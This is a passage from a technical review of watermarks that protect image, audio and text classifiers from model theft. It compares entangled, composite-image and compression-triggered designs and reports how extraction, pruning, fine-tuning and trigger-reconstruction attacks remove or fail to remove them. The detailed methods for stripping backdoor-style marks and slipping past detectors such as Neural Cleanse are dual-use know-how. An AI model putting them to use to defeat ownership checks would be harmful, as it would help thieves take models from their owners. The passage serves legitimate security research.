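The owner first picks a source class and a target class. The source can be a class from the task, such as the digit "1", or from another dataset. The target must differ enough from the source that a model trained without the watermark wouldn't confuse the two, even after the owner adds the trigger.

Next, the owner decides where to put the trigger. Jia and colleagues use the SNNL to compare the source images with ordinary members of the target class, and compute its gradient with respect to the source images' pixels. Changing a pixel with a large gradient would strongly affect the overlap. The owner slides the trigger's shape across this map of gradients and places it where the total is highest. For a white square on a "1", this is where the square most affects how closely the network's representation of the image resembles that of a "9".

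The training loss then combines the usual classification error with the overlap in each layer *l*:

*L* = cross-entropy − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the correct label too low a probability. Because the SNNL is subtracted, training increases it while reducing the classification error, and κ sets the balance between the two. Suppose two single-layer networks label everything equally well, with a cross-entropy of 0.10, and have the representations from the two examples above. With κ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.10 for the first network and about −0.24 for the second. The ordinary training loss would be the same for both networks, but training with this loss favours the one with the mixed representations.

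The two groups in the SNNL are the watermark samples and ordinary members of the *target* class. In the digit example, the network has to represent a "1" with a square much as it represents a real "9", while still recognising a plain "1" as a 1. Trained on cross-entropy alone, the network could learn a separate rule that maps the square to "9". The added term pushes it to give the square some of the same internal effects as the shape of a 9, so later training on real 9s should reinforce the mark.

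Jia and colleagues alternate between two kinds of batch. Most batches contain only ordinary data, with κ set to zero so that the network just learns its task. At regular intervals, they apply the full loss to a batch of watermark samples and real members of the target class, all with the target label. They include the real members because the SNNL can only compare points within a batch. They also learn each layer's temperature by gradient steps during training, as Frosst and colleagues do.

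This loss rewards overlap only in the victim's hidden layers, but a thief who extracts the model sees just its answers to ordinary inputs. The earlier two-input network lost its mark in extraction even though the mark and the task shared a neuron. Experiments therefore have to test whether the stronger overlap helps the mark survive extraction.

### How much of the mark reaches a copy

Jia and colleagues trained some models with an entangled mark and others, for comparison, with an ordinary mark learned through cross-entropy alone. To simulate theft, they queried each model with its own training inputs and trained a new network on the answers. Few real thieves would have the advantage of those inputs.

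Besides the image datasets already introduced, the experiments used Speech Commands, a collection of short spoken words, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used Fashion-MNIST twice, once with a smaller convolutional network and once with a residual network (ResNet). The table shows the victim model's accuracy and the extracted copy's success rates after subtracting the clean-model rate.

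| Task | Accuracy, ordinary mark | Accuracy, entangled mark | Success in copy, ordinary mark | Success in copy, entangled mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.31% | 65.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.48% | 90.31% | 8.96% | 58.10% |
| Speech Commands | 98.11% | 97.50% | 3.55% | 41.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST (ResNet) | 91.64% | 88.33% | 5.68% | 24.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 85.41% | 7.83% | 18.74% |
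| CIFAR-100 | 54.11% | 53.85% | 8.31% | 21.55% |

On average, the copies gave the owner's label for 38.39% of entangled watermark samples and 5.77% of ordinary ones. The entangled mark did better in every row, so the added term helps a mark survive extraction.

The success rate in the copy averages 55% in the first three rows, though, and 22% in the last three. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 58% to 25% when the researchers switched to a ResNet. This may mean that the network matters as well as the task, but the researchers also took the ResNet's marks from a foreign dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the deeper network from that of the foreign samples.

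On CIFAR-10, the mark was weak even before any theft, as the victim model itself gave the owner's label for only 25.74% of the watermark samples. The copy's rate of 18.74% is nearly three quarters of that, so most of what the victim had learned did carry over. In a later rerun for *T2S*, the mark was embedded more firmly but still transferred poorly. The victim responded to all of the watermark samples, while the copies responded to only 15.00%, with large differences between runs.

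In that rerun, the mark also depended on how much the query interface revealed. The 15.00% was for a thief who received the full list of probabilities, and the figure fell to 0.60% for one who received only the top label. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Honeytrace*, saw the same pattern with a different network and different query images, with 39.90% after plain extraction and 8.90% when the thief used only top labels. They think that marks of this kind are passed on through small increases in the target class's probability on ordinary inputs that resemble the watermark samples. A top label usually discards that information. If they are right, the entangled mark reaches the copy through details of the victim's answers that a copy can largely do without, which weakens the argument for entanglement.

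### Queries and the owner's costs

A success rate of about 20% can still be enough to identify a copy. At a rate of 23%, about 30 queries give 95% confidence, and four of the six copies in the table are above that rate. The CIFAR-10 copy has the lowest rate and needs just under 100 queries. The CIFAR-100 copy is easier to identify than its 21.55% rate might suggest, because a model guessing at random among 100 classes would give the owner's label only 1% of the time.

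A test at 95% confidence may wrongly accuse one innocent model in twenty, which is a lot for an accusation of theft. Xu and colleagues suggest a much stricter standard, under which the test accuses an innocent model once in 10,000 times and misses a stolen one once in a hundred. Their formula for the number of queries is

*N* = 2(*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)²/*d*²

Here *d* is the watermark success rate, and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are constants set by the two permitted error rates, about 3.89 and 2.33 at this standard. The formula gives about 180 queries for the MNIST copy and about 2,200 for the CIFAR-10 copy. An owner could afford 2,200 queries on most paid services, but a rival who watches for unusual traffic would be more likely to notice them. Because *N* is inversely proportional to the square of the success rate, a thief who halves the rate forces the owner to send four times as many queries.

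The entangled mark reduced the victim's accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points compared with an ordinary mark. Most of that reduction came from the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, which lost 3.31 points. The other five models lost about 0.3 points on average. The mark therefore has little effect on accuracy in the smaller networks, but an owner with a ResNet has to decide whether a 25% watermark rate in the copy is worth losing three points of accuracy.

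The entangled mark makes the owner's model less accurate, but this doesn't show that removing the mark would harm the model. If anything, it gives a thief a reason to remove it. The ResNet with the ordinary mark was over three points more accurate, so some set of weights does the task better without the entangled mark. A thief who could find such weights by retraining would end up with a better model than the one they stole.

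### Pruning and fine-pruning

Jia and colleagues' strongest evidence that removing the watermark damages the model comes from pruning. By the time they had deleted enough neurons to bring the watermark's success rate below 20%, the model had lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy. A thief would have little use for such a model, and the owner could probably still have identified it, since a success rate of 18.74% was enough to claim ownership on CIFAR-10.

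This is what the theory predicts, since entanglement leaves the thief no quiet neurons that carry only the mark.

But how hard the mark is to remove depends on the easiest attack that works, and pruning alone is crude because it can only switch neurons off. It can't change how a neuron that serves both the task and the mark responds to the square. Against the shared-neuron backdoor of Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning alone worked about as well as pruning followed by fine-tuning, so retraining seems to account for most of the removal.

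The entangled mark survived fine-pruning in Jia and colleagues' tests, which looks like an advance on the shared-neuron backdoor. But an important difference is that the thief in those tests fine-tuned on labels from the marked victim, whereas Liu and colleagues retrained on clean data with correct labels.

Those labels carry the mark. A copy made by extraction is never trained on watermark samples, so any trace of the mark in it comes from the victim's labels for ordinary inputs. If the thief prunes the copy to weaken the mark and then fine-tunes it on the same labels, the fine-tuning resumes the extraction. It corrects the differences between the pruned copy and the victim, including those that had weakened the mark.

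The choice makes sense for the thief that Jia and colleagues had in mind, who steals through queries because labelled data is scarce. But the test doesn't measure how well the mark survives when a thief has even a modest set of correctly labelled examples, because the marked network no longer acts as the teacher on those. Other thieves, such as an insider who takes the weights or a licensed customer with their own data, might well have such examples. To show that removing the entangled mark by fine-pruning reduces accuracy in general, the experiment would need to use true labels and compare the loss with that from removing an ordinary mark.

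### Searching for the trigger

A thief who could reconstruct the trigger could attack the watermark more directly. Neural Cleanse, described earlier, flags labels with suspiciously small triggers. It computes an anomaly index for each label by taking the distance between the label's trigger size and the median size, then dividing by the typical spread of the sizes. It treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

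The model with the ordinary mark had an index of 8.84, which clearly reveals the mark, but the model with the entangled mark had an index of only 1.24, so the method classified it as clean. This suggests that entanglement hides the shortcut that the search relies on. The result fits the evidence that malicious backdoors are harder to find when they overlap with the task.

Even when the index is low, a thief who already suspects a watermark could reconstruct a candidate trigger for every label and retrain the network to ignore them all. On a traffic-sign classifier with a separate malicious backdoor for every label, the outlier test also missed the backdoors, but the search still recovered the triggers. Retraining against all of them reduced their average success rate to under 3%.

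Another version of the search handles triggers that work on only one source class, as the marks of Jia and colleagues do. It checks every ordered pair of source and target classes, or 90 pairs for ten classes, and it found such a backdoor in a digit classifier. Neither result involved an entangled mark, and the trigger may be harder to reconstruct when the target class and the watermark samples share features. Still, the anomaly index of 1.24 shows only that the standard detector misses the mark, not that a thief can't reconstruct it.

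Jia and colleagues also tested transfer learning, in which someone adapts a trained network to a related task. They retrained a marked classifier of German traffic signs on US signs. This matters to an owner whose model might reappear in another product, but it is hard to interpret as a test of how much performance a thief loses by removing the mark. The thief has abandoned the original task, so accuracy on that task no longer measures their loss. The ownership test also changes, because the target class is a particular German sign that may have no US counterpart.

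### When the thief guesses the classes

All the attacks described so far use general methods. Jia and colleagues also considered a thief who knows how the scheme works but doesn't know the trigger or the source and target classes. This thief guesses the two classes and directs the attack at that pair.

On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate in the copy was 48.81% without this attack. It fell to 22.82% when the thief guessed the wrong pair and to 6.34% when the thief guessed correctly.

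If the thief guesses wrong, the owner can still claim ownership with slightly more than 30 queries. If the thief guesses right, the watermark's success rate is below the 10% that the ownership test allows an innocent model with ten classes, so the claim fails. A single random guess has a 1 in 90 chance of being right, and the thief can't check it because measuring the success rate requires the watermark samples.

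These odds are reassuring only if the thief stops after one guess. Even the wrong guess removed more than half of the mark, and a thief could attack several pairs, or rule some out by looking at which classes the network confuses. Repeated attacks might damage the model's accuracy, as entanglement is meant to ensure, but the figures for a single guess don't show whether they would.

The gap between 22.82% and 6.34% also shows how much of the protection comes from secrecy. Both thieves attacked a mark entangled in the same way, and they differed only in whether they knew which two classes to attack. If entanglement made the mark inseparable from the task, that knowledge should have been much less useful. The thief who guessed correctly still didn't have the trigger, which the scheme assumes the owner can keep secret until a dispute.

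## Experiments that build the mark from ordinary training data

Jia and colleagues use an extra training term to entangle a foreign trigger, such as a white square, with the task. Later designers tried to get the same overlap by building the watermark samples entirely from ordinary training images. The network should then process these samples with the features it already uses for the task.

Some of these designers say that removing their mark will damage the model, but many of their experiments stop while the mark is still intact, so they don't show how much damage removal would do.

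### Real images with false labels

The simplest sample of this kind is an unchanged training image that the owner mislabels. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) uses such samples to defeat a thief who inspects incoming queries. The thief trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 5,000 ordinary images. Reconstruction tends to erase logos and noise, and on CIFAR-10 it cut the success rate of a grey "TEST" stamp from 100% to 6.9%. An unchanged image has no stamp to erase, and the thief can't see the false label because it isn't part of the query.

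Namba and Sakuma found that even when the watermark samples looked exactly like task data, a thief could still remove the mark on some datasets by modifying the model. Their remedy, exponential weighting, trains the network so that only weights with large absolute values contribute to its predictions. Pruning the smallest weights should then affect the mark less. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) explains that the aim is to make it harder for changes to the model to alter its answers on the watermark samples. Exponential weighting does not tie the mark to the task, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) ranked it among the most vulnerable of 11 schemes.

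When Namba and Sakuma tested earlier marks, they limited how much accuracy the thief could lose, which many later experiments do not. The thief pruned the network, retrained it for ten epochs (passes through the data), and could choose any pruning rate that kept the loss of accuracy under 10%. After this attack, the success rates of nine marks on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1% to 99%. A mark's survival of pruning therefore means little without knowing how hard the thief pruned and how much accuracy the network lost.

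Relabelled images also transfer poorly to extracted copies. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that these images end up close to the copy's decision boundary, where its predicted class changes, so a small difference between the copy and the victim model can change the label.

Margin-based watermarking, presented by Kim, Lee and colleagues in 2023, tries to prevent this. The owner again gives random labels to a few training images. During training, a search called projected gradient ascent finds small changes to each image that make the network less likely to give it the owner's label, and the network learns to give that label to the changed versions too. This pushes the boundary away from the images, so a copy with a slightly different boundary should still give them the owner's labels.

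Yang and colleagues reran this scheme while testing their own. On CIFAR-10 they copied the marked model with Knockoff, an extraction attack that chooses its queries from a large pool of public images. The copy responded to 21.76% of the watermark samples, against 10.24% for an unmarked model. When the thief received only the top label for each query, the rate fell to 18.08% and the copy was 74.04% accurate. Copies of models marked with stamps or noise were 73.7% to 74.8% accurate under the same attack. The copy therefore lost most of the margin-based mark with no more loss of accuracy than copying usually causes.

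The owner's model may lose more accuracy. In the same rerun, the CIFAR-100 model with the margin-based mark was 41.20% accurate, ten points below an unmarked one. In a rerun for *ComMark*, the loss on CIFAR-100 was less than two points, but the CIFAR-10 copies responded to only 11% to 14% of the samples, barely more than chance. Designers of competing marks ran both experiments. Their teams overlap, and they may not have tuned the scheme as well as its inventors did.

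### Two training images in one picture

In *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a mark that couldn't be removed without making the model worse at its task. They argue that earlier marks were weak because they relied on features that don't occur in the training data, and a network can forget such features when it trains further.

Each of their watermark samples combines two training images from different classes and carries the label of a third. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an airplane and a cat together get the label "automobile". The "direct" version puts one image in the top-left corner of a white canvas and the other in the bottom-right corner. The "invisible" version blends two images *A* and *B* pixel by pixel:

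*r*·*A* + (1 − *r*)·*B*

At *r* = 0.5, the setting in the robustness tests, a pixel with brightness 200 in one image and 100 in the other becomes 150.

Although these samples contain only task data, they look somewhat different from it. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier to separate them from normal images. It detected almost every direct sample because of the white areas. It also detected 77% of the blends, but wrongly flagged 44% of the normal images.

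The other half of the design is random weight masking. At each training step, Wen and colleagues set a random selection of the convolutional weights to zero, scale up the others to compensate, and update only the weights that remain. Because the next mask may remove any small group of weights, the network can't depend on one and has to spread both the task and the mark across many weights.

The tests covered four image datasets, with 90 watermark samples each time. In the fine-tuning attack, the thief trained the model on 1,000 to 2,000 ordinary images for up to 200 epochs. Both the direct and blended versions of the mark kept a 100% success rate, and accuracy barely changed. Both also stayed at 100% on CIFAR-10 after pruning deleted 80% of the weights. When the thief transferred the model from CIFAR-10 to ten classes of CIFAR-100, the rate fell to 82.2% for the direct version and 86.7% for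 the blended one.

Ninety samples are enough to prove ownership at these rates but too few for close comparisons, because the difference between 82.2% and 86.7% is only four images.

The mark survived fine-tuning, but the attack was mild. Neither the mark nor the accuracy changed, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy a thief would lose by removing the mark. Fine-tuning has little to correct in a network that already fits ordinary images. For the transfer test, Wen and colleagues used learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.00001. Yang and colleagues start training their own networks at 0.001, which is 10 to 100 times higher. A real thief could try a higher rate and stop when accuracy began to fall.

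The pruning tests come closer to measuring how much removing the mark harms the model, because pruning does eventually ruin the model. At a pruning rate of 90%, accuracy fell by more than 30% on average, while the mark's success rate was still 97% for the blends and almost 100% for the direct samples. On CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped sharply beyond a pruning rate of 60%, but the direct mark stayed at 100% throughout. A thief who relied on pruning alone would therefore ruin the model before removing the mark.

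This is good for the owner, but it isn't what coupling predicts, since a mark that depended on the features the task uses should fail when they do. Wen and colleagues suggest instead that the mark needs much less of the network's capacity than the task does. A mark that needs little capacity and still works after the task fails seems more like a robust, separate backdoor than something the network depends on. The transfer tests showed the same pattern. After moves from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits and from CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), accuracy on the original task fell by more than 30%, but the mark stayed above 70%.

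### How much of this comes from masking

Wen and colleagues also trained models without masking, which helps separate its effect from that of the samples. After fine-tuning, the success rate was about 10% higher with masking on average over the four datasets, and more than 20% higher on CIFAR-100. Masking made a far larger difference under heavy pruning. With 80% of the weights deleted from a Tiny-ImageNet model, the direct mark's success rate was over 90% with masking and under 20% without it.

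Samples made from task data gave much of the resistance to fine-tuning, but on Tiny-ImageNet they gave hardly any protection against heavy pruning. That protection came from masking, because pruning removes weights and masking trains the network to work with many of them missing. The rival marks that Wen and colleagues reran were not trained this way.

The most useful comparison would have been an ordinary mark, such as a stamp or an abstract picture, trained with masking. If that mark survived pruning equally well, the composition of the samples would matter little for resistance to pruning. Wen and colleagues also credit masking for the higher accuracy of their marked Tiny-ImageNet models, which was almost 70%, against 66% for the unmarked model. Their finding that the mark doesn't reduce accuracy therefore depends partly on masking, which an owner could use without any watermark.

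### Keeping the mark's answers close to the task's

Wen and colleagues assumed that the thief has the weights. In *MEA-Defender*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) combined images in a similar way to protect against extraction. For their usual CIFAR-10 sample, they pasted part of an automobile over the right half of an airplane and labeled the result "bird". They reasoned that a thief who wants to copy the whole task will query the model with both airplanes and automobiles, and so will cover everything the sample contains.

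They also control the model's full answer to a watermark sample, which consists of a probability for every class. Their watermark loss has two parts:

*L*ʷ = β₁ [KL(*f*(*w*), *f*(*a*)) + KL(*f*(*w*), *f*(*b*))] + β₂ · cross-entropy(*f*(*w*), target)

*f* is the model's output, *w* is a watermark sample, and *a* and *b* are ordinary images from the two source classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first part pulls the model's output for *w* towards its outputs for airplanes and automobiles, while the second pulls it towards "bird". For example, an output of 40% bird, 30% airplane and 30% automobile would be a compromise that keeps "bird" as the top label. Because the two parts conflict, an algorithm adjusts the weights of the losses during training.

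A further term, the evasion loss, trains the model to label images that combine airplanes and automobiles in other ways as either an airplane or an automobile. It reduced the share of these images that triggered the mark from about half to about 5%.

The loss on the answers mattered more than the composition of the samples, since building samples from task data was not enough to carry the mark into a copy. When Lv and colleagues trained with only the "bird" part of the watermark loss, a CIFAR-10 copy responded to 26.95% of the watermark samples, below their detection threshold of 30%. When they used both parts, a copy with about the same accuracy responded to 76.20%.

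With the full loss, the mark transferred well. The marked CIFAR-10 model was 81.82% accurate, and three extraction attacks produced copies that were nearly as accurate (81.18% to 81.70%). The mark's success rate on these copies was 84% to 98%. The average success rate over all the supervised tasks, which included news articles and spoken commands, was 82.84%. The lowest was 59.20%, for a model that recognises 1,283 faces. This is much better evidence that a mark survives extraction than Jia and colleagues had for CIFAR-10.

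*Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (2024) reports that a related design gives good results against extraction. Its watermark samples are images that show several features at once, and an extra training term acts on the features the network learns.

Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their mark doesn't survive when the thief sees only top labels, but they consider this tolerable because such copies are usually worse. In the rerun by Yang and colleagues, though, the difference in accuracy was sometimes small. A Knockoff copy of the CIFAR-10 model was 69.50% accurate with full probabilities and 67.38% accurate with top labels, while the mark's success rate dropped from 92.15% to 36.17%. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate dropped from 91.22% to 26.35%, which is below the threshold. Losing the mark there reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points, from 64.49% to 59.86%,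 although both copies were far less accurate than the victim model, at 88.86%.

The removal tests on MEA-Defender vary in strength. A thief with the weights fine-tuned the marked models for 100 epochs on ordinary samples. The mark stayed at 70% or above and accuracy was stable, so this test also does not show that trying to remove the mark lowers accuracy. A thief who had extracted a copy fine-tuned it on the same images as before. If they kept the victim's answers as labels, this only continued the extraction, as in the fine-pruning test by Jia and colleagues.

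Pruning did remove the mark in some cases. In the supervised Fashion-MNIST model and a self-supervised CIFAR-10 model (one that learned from unlabelled images), the mark and task accuracy collapsed together once pruning passed 80%, as they should if the mark is entangled with the task. In the supervised CIFAR-10 model, however, 80% pruning reduced task accuracy to 12.13%, close to guessing, but left the mark at 63.90%.

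Lv and colleagues also tested the mark against a thief who knows that the samples are mixtures. The thief trained the copy on random mixtures with wrong labels, to disrupt its response to mixed images in general. The mark's success rate was still 60.67% when this training took place during extraction and 68.15% when it came afterwards. The evasion loss may partly explain this, because it has already taught the model to treat other mixtures differently from the owner's. Xiao and colleagues later removed both this mark and the margin-based one with a purpose-built attack.

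### Four classes chosen to span the task

DeepTracer, the design by Yang and colleagues that tiles four small images into one picture, extends the same idea. The owner chooses classes that are far apart, because a sample made from two similar classes would share only a small part of the task's features. To find them, the owner uses an unmarked network to turn each training image into a list of features, then averages these lists for each class. A standard clustering method, *k*-means, sorts the class averages into four groups, and the owner takes the class nearest the centre of each. For CIFAR-10 this gave airplane, cat, horse and truck. The owner then picks as the target the class to which an unmarked network assigns the lowest probability for the finished pictures, which was "frog".

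To the usual losses for the task and the mark, DeepTracer adds a *same-class coupling loss*. It acts on the network's last layer. If *f*ᵢ is the output for sample *i*, *y*ᵢ its label and *c*ⱼ the average output for class *j*, the two parts of the loss are:

*L*ᵢₙₜᵣₐ = average over *i* of ‖*f*ᵢ − *c*(*y*ᵢ)‖²

*L*ᵢₙₜₑᵣ = average over *i* of Σ max(0, *m* − ‖*f*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖)², summed over all classes *j* other than *y*ᵢ

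The first part pulls every sample towards the centre of its labelled class, so watermark samples move towards real frogs. The second part penalises a sample for coming within a distance *m* of any other class. If *m* is 5 and a marked picture lies 3 away from the average truck, the penalty is 4, and it falls to zero once the distance reaches 5.

DeepTracer pushes the model's outputs for watermark samples away from their source classes and towards the target class. MEA-Defender does nearly the reverse, keeping these outputs near the source classes. DeepTracer's mark also transfers well, so transfer does not require closeness to the source classes.

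In DeepTracer, the watermark samples contribute more than the coupling loss. A CIFAR-10 copy responded to 82.30% of the samples with only the ordinary watermark loss, and to 94.61% with the coupling loss added. Choosing the source classes at random reduced that rate to 85.26%. Changing the layout had a larger effect, with other ways of combining images giving rates from 41.84% to 81.58%. Most of these layouts used two classes or cropped away part of each picture.

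Finally, the owner filters the samples. They steal their own model to get a practice copy, then keep the samples that get the target label from both the victim and the practice copy but not from an unmarked network. Of these, they select the 2,000 that the practice copy labels most confidently. This raised the success rate in the CIFAR-10 copy from 94.61% to 98.75% and lowered the clean-model rate to 0%. Filtering makes the ownership test more sensitive, but it can't make the mark harder to remove because it doesn't change the model.

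### Six ways of stealing the model

Yang and colleagues compared three extraction attacks, each using either full probabilities or top labels only. The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 victim model with an accuracy of 85.59%. JBDA starts with a few real training images and alters them to make more queries, while DFME needs no real images because it trains a generator to produce synthetic ones.

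| Attack | What the thief sees | Accuracy of the copy | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA | Probabilities | 66.32% | 82.05% |
| JBDA | Top label | 57.98% | 77.10% |
| Knockoff | Probabilities | 75.87% | 98.75% |
| Knockoff | Top label | 67.01% | 74.70% |
| DFME | Probabilities | 25.85% | 100.00% |
| DFME | Top label | 16.69% | 97.15% |

The mark was far above the 20% detection threshold each time. It also passed all six tests on Fashion-MNIST and all six on CIFAR-100, where the lowest rate was 31.50%. Its survival with top labels clearly improves on MEA-Defender. The DFME results count for less because the copies were only 17% or 26% accurate on a ten-class task, too inaccurate to be useful to a thief. The same applies to ImageNet, where the mark survived at over 99% in copies that were only about 19% accurate.

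Copies of DeepTracer models were sometimes less accurate than copies of models with ordinary marks. On CIFAR-10, the Knockoff copy made with full probabilities was about five points less accurate than copies of models with a stamp or added noise, although the victim models were about equally accurate. Entanglement could have caused this loss, but on Fashion-MNIST the DeepTracer copy was about four points more accurate than copies of models with a stamp.

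### Accuracy at the point of removal

Yang and colleagues again found that the mark survived 100 epochs of fine-tuning, under all four of Adi and colleagues' procedures. The mark's lowest success rate was 56.70%, after they reset the last layer of a CIFAR-100 model and retrained the whole network. Pruning removed the mark at a rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 and at a rate of 100%, which leaves no weights, on the other two datasets.

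Some of their other experiments weakened the mark past the detection threshold and recorded accuracy along the way, so they show directly how much accuracy is lost when the mark is removed. The table shows three of these experiments on CIFAR-10 copies. In each case, the undamaged copy is the one from the same series with ample queries, a low learning rate or 16-bit weights.

| What weakened the mark | Accuracy of undamaged copy | Accuracy with mark below 20% | Cost in points |
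|---|---|---|---|
| Only 100,000 queries | 75.87% | 43.28% | 33 |
| A very high learning rate (Adagrad optimiser) | 77.41% | 39.21% | 38 |
| Storing each weight in 2 bits | 75.67% | 10.00% | 66 |

Most of the other designs lack these measurements, which show that removing the mark does a lot of damage to the model. But using too few queries or too coarse weights degrades everything the copy has learned, without targeting the mark. The results therefore show that the mark is no more fragile than the model's performance on the task. A skilled thief would look for an attack that removes the mark with less harm to that performance. The tests also don't include an ordinary mark for comparison, so they can't show how much of the damage is due to coupling.

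Another of their experiments shows that the mark can weaken with almost no loss of accuracy. The thief queried the CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-10 images and trained copies with different architectures. A copy with the victim's own architecture was 83.49% accurate and responded to 83.45% of the watermark samples. A copy built on DenseNet161, a much deeper network, was 83.30% accurate but responded to only 42.30% of the samples, about half as many. The owner could still prove theft at that rate.

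The theory also doesn't predict the effect of the thief's choice of queries. When the thief used CIFAR-100 images instead of images from the real task, CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy fell to 80.09% but the mark's success rate rose to 99.65%. If the mark spreads because the thief's queries resemble the task, the queries closest to the task should transfer it best. Yang and colleagues suggest that more varied images make the mark's mixed features easier to learn. The filtering may also contribute, since the owner's practice copy learned from Tiny-ImageNet, which is also more varied.

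Yang and colleagues also tested the watermark against a thief who knows that each watermark sample is made of four tiled images. The thief tiled images from random classes, gave the results random labels, and fine-tuned the copy on them along with ordinary data. The watermark's success rate dropped quickly, then levelled off above 40%. When the thief also knew the four source classes, it fell to 27.10%. That is still good evidence of theft, because unmarked models almost never respond to the samples, but it leaves the owner a much smaller margin.

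The thief's random labels were also a poor choice, because about one in ten would be "frog", the owner's target label, which reinforces the mark. If the thief instead labelled each picture as one of the four things it shows, no picture would be labelled "frog", since the target is not a source class. That would be closer to the attack the theory suggests, in which the thief corrects the model on inputs resembling the watermark samples.

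### Compression as the trigger

*ComMark* uses whole training images and makes the loss of fine detail the trigger. The owner divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. The owner then rounds the strengths of these patterns, as JPEG does, which discards much of the finest detail. The rebuilt image looks unchanged to a person, and the owner gives it the target label. During training, half the data in each epoch goes through simulated disturbances such as cropping, noise and blur, and a similarity loss pulls samples with the same label together.

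The samples are very close to task data, perhaps too close. The owner's JPEG-style compression triggers the mark over 99% of the time, while other kinds of compression trigger it less than 20% of the time. Photographs often reach a model as JPEG files, so an honest user who happened to compress them in the same way as the owner would presumably get wrong answers.

On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 98.10% after fine-tuning and above 95% after the thief pruned 90% of the weights. The mark disappeared only when the thief stored each weight in 2 bits. The fine-tuning ran for 100 epochs on correctly labelled training data but updated only the last layer. It could not change any part of the mark in the earlier layers, so this fine-tuning is one of the mildest removal tests in the group.

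Many of the extraction results are also hard to use because the copies were inaccurate. The marked traffic-sign classifier was 94.06% accurate, but its six copies were between 3.74% and 30.10% accurate. Their success rates were 98% or more, which a broken copy could match by giving the target label to nearly every image. The CIFAR-10 copies are more informative. The best of them, which the thief made with CIFAR-10 queries, was 77.57% accurate and had a success rate of 98.13%.

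The fine-tuning tests on sound, text and video provide the clearest evidence on whether removing the mark harms the model, and they count against the claim that it does. In all five classification tasks, fine-tuning weakened the mark and made the model more accurate. For news topics, the mark's success rate fell from 96.30% to 78.89% while accuracy rose from 86.96% to 89.14%. For film reviews, the success rate fell from 99.40% to 86.75% while accuracy rose from 88.00% to 94.40%. An unmarked model gives the owner's label for 48.80% of the film-review samples, so the marked model's lead over it shrank by about a quarter. The owner could still detect the mark in every case.

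## Tests by other researchers with general removal methods

Designers choose the attacks when they test their own marks, but other researchers have run a wider range of removal methods on entangled marks, mostly on the one by Jia and colleagues. On small images, several methods removed that mark while lowering accuracy by about two points or less. The mark resisted removal better on larger images.

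### Eleven marks against a thief who picks the best attack

Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some attacks alter each input before it reaches the model, for instance by blurring it. Others modify the stolen model's weights or train a new copy. An attack counted as successful only if it brought the watermark below its detection threshold and reduced the model's accuracy by at most five points.

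Both the marks and the attacks have settings, such as a learning rate or the strength of the entangling term, and a poor choice could make a good mark look weak. Lukas and colleagues therefore treated the choice as a game between the owner and the thief. They ran the attacks at various settings against each setting of the mark and scored every pairing. A failed attack scored zero, and a successful one scored the accuracy of the thief's copy. The owner then picks the setting that keeps the thief's best score as low as possible:

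min over owner's settings *d* of [max over thief's settings *a* of score(*d*, *a*)]

Suppose the owner can choose between two settings. The thief's best successful attack leaves a copy that is 93% accurate under the first setting and 90% accurate under the second, so the owner picks the second. The mark is robust only if some setting makes every attack score zero.

The game favors the thief because it assumes the thief always finds the best attack. A real thief can't see the scores without the watermark samples. The game therefore gives the smallest loss of accuracy needed to remove the mark among the attacks tested, and many thieves would lose more. It also gave the owner of the entangled mark few options. Lukas and colleagues tried three strengths for the entangling term on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet, where they entangled a single layer to save memory.

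None of the eleven marks was robust. On CIFAR-10, the thief could remove any of them and lose less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the entangled mark lowered accuracy by three points, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most two.

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the entangled mark survived plain extraction into a new network of the same design. On CIFAR-10, extraction into a network of a different design, a DenseNet, removed it. So did strong regularization, which shrinks the weights heavily for a few epochs and then fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy. On ImageNet, the mark survived both attacks, and it was the only one that no modification of the weights could remove within the five-point limit.

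Transfer learning removed the entangled mark on both datasets. The thief started with a network that Google had trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, and gave it a new last layer. The thief trained only that layer on the victim's answers at first, then the whole network for five epochs. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the mark depends on low-level features, the simple patterns that a network's early layers detect. A pretrained network already has such features, so it doesn't have to learn them from the victim's answers as a copy trained from scratch does.

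Part of the three-point loss on ImageNet is the loss that extraction usually causes, rather than the effect of removing the mark, because transfer learning does not modify the stolen weights. The comparison also uses the best attack on each mark rather than the same attack on all of them. For the other ten marks, the thief could modify the stolen weights instead.

The entangled mark ruled out that option on ImageNet. The thief had to copy the model instead, which took about 23 hours of computing and cost around $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training a model from scratch. The computing is a negligible obstacle in either case, but a thief might struggle to find the half a million images that copying requires.

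Lukas and colleagues also noticed that models with this mark sometimes stopped recognising an entire class, which on ImageNet lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1% because there are 1,000 classes. They marked their ImageNet network by training it to label images of tiger sharks with a small square as hammerheads. If a marked network also started calling ordinary tiger sharks hammerheads, every tiger shark image the thief queried would help pass the mark to the copy. The mark would then survive in copies partly because of the damaged class and partly because of entanglement.

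### A mark that grew stronger with fine-tuning

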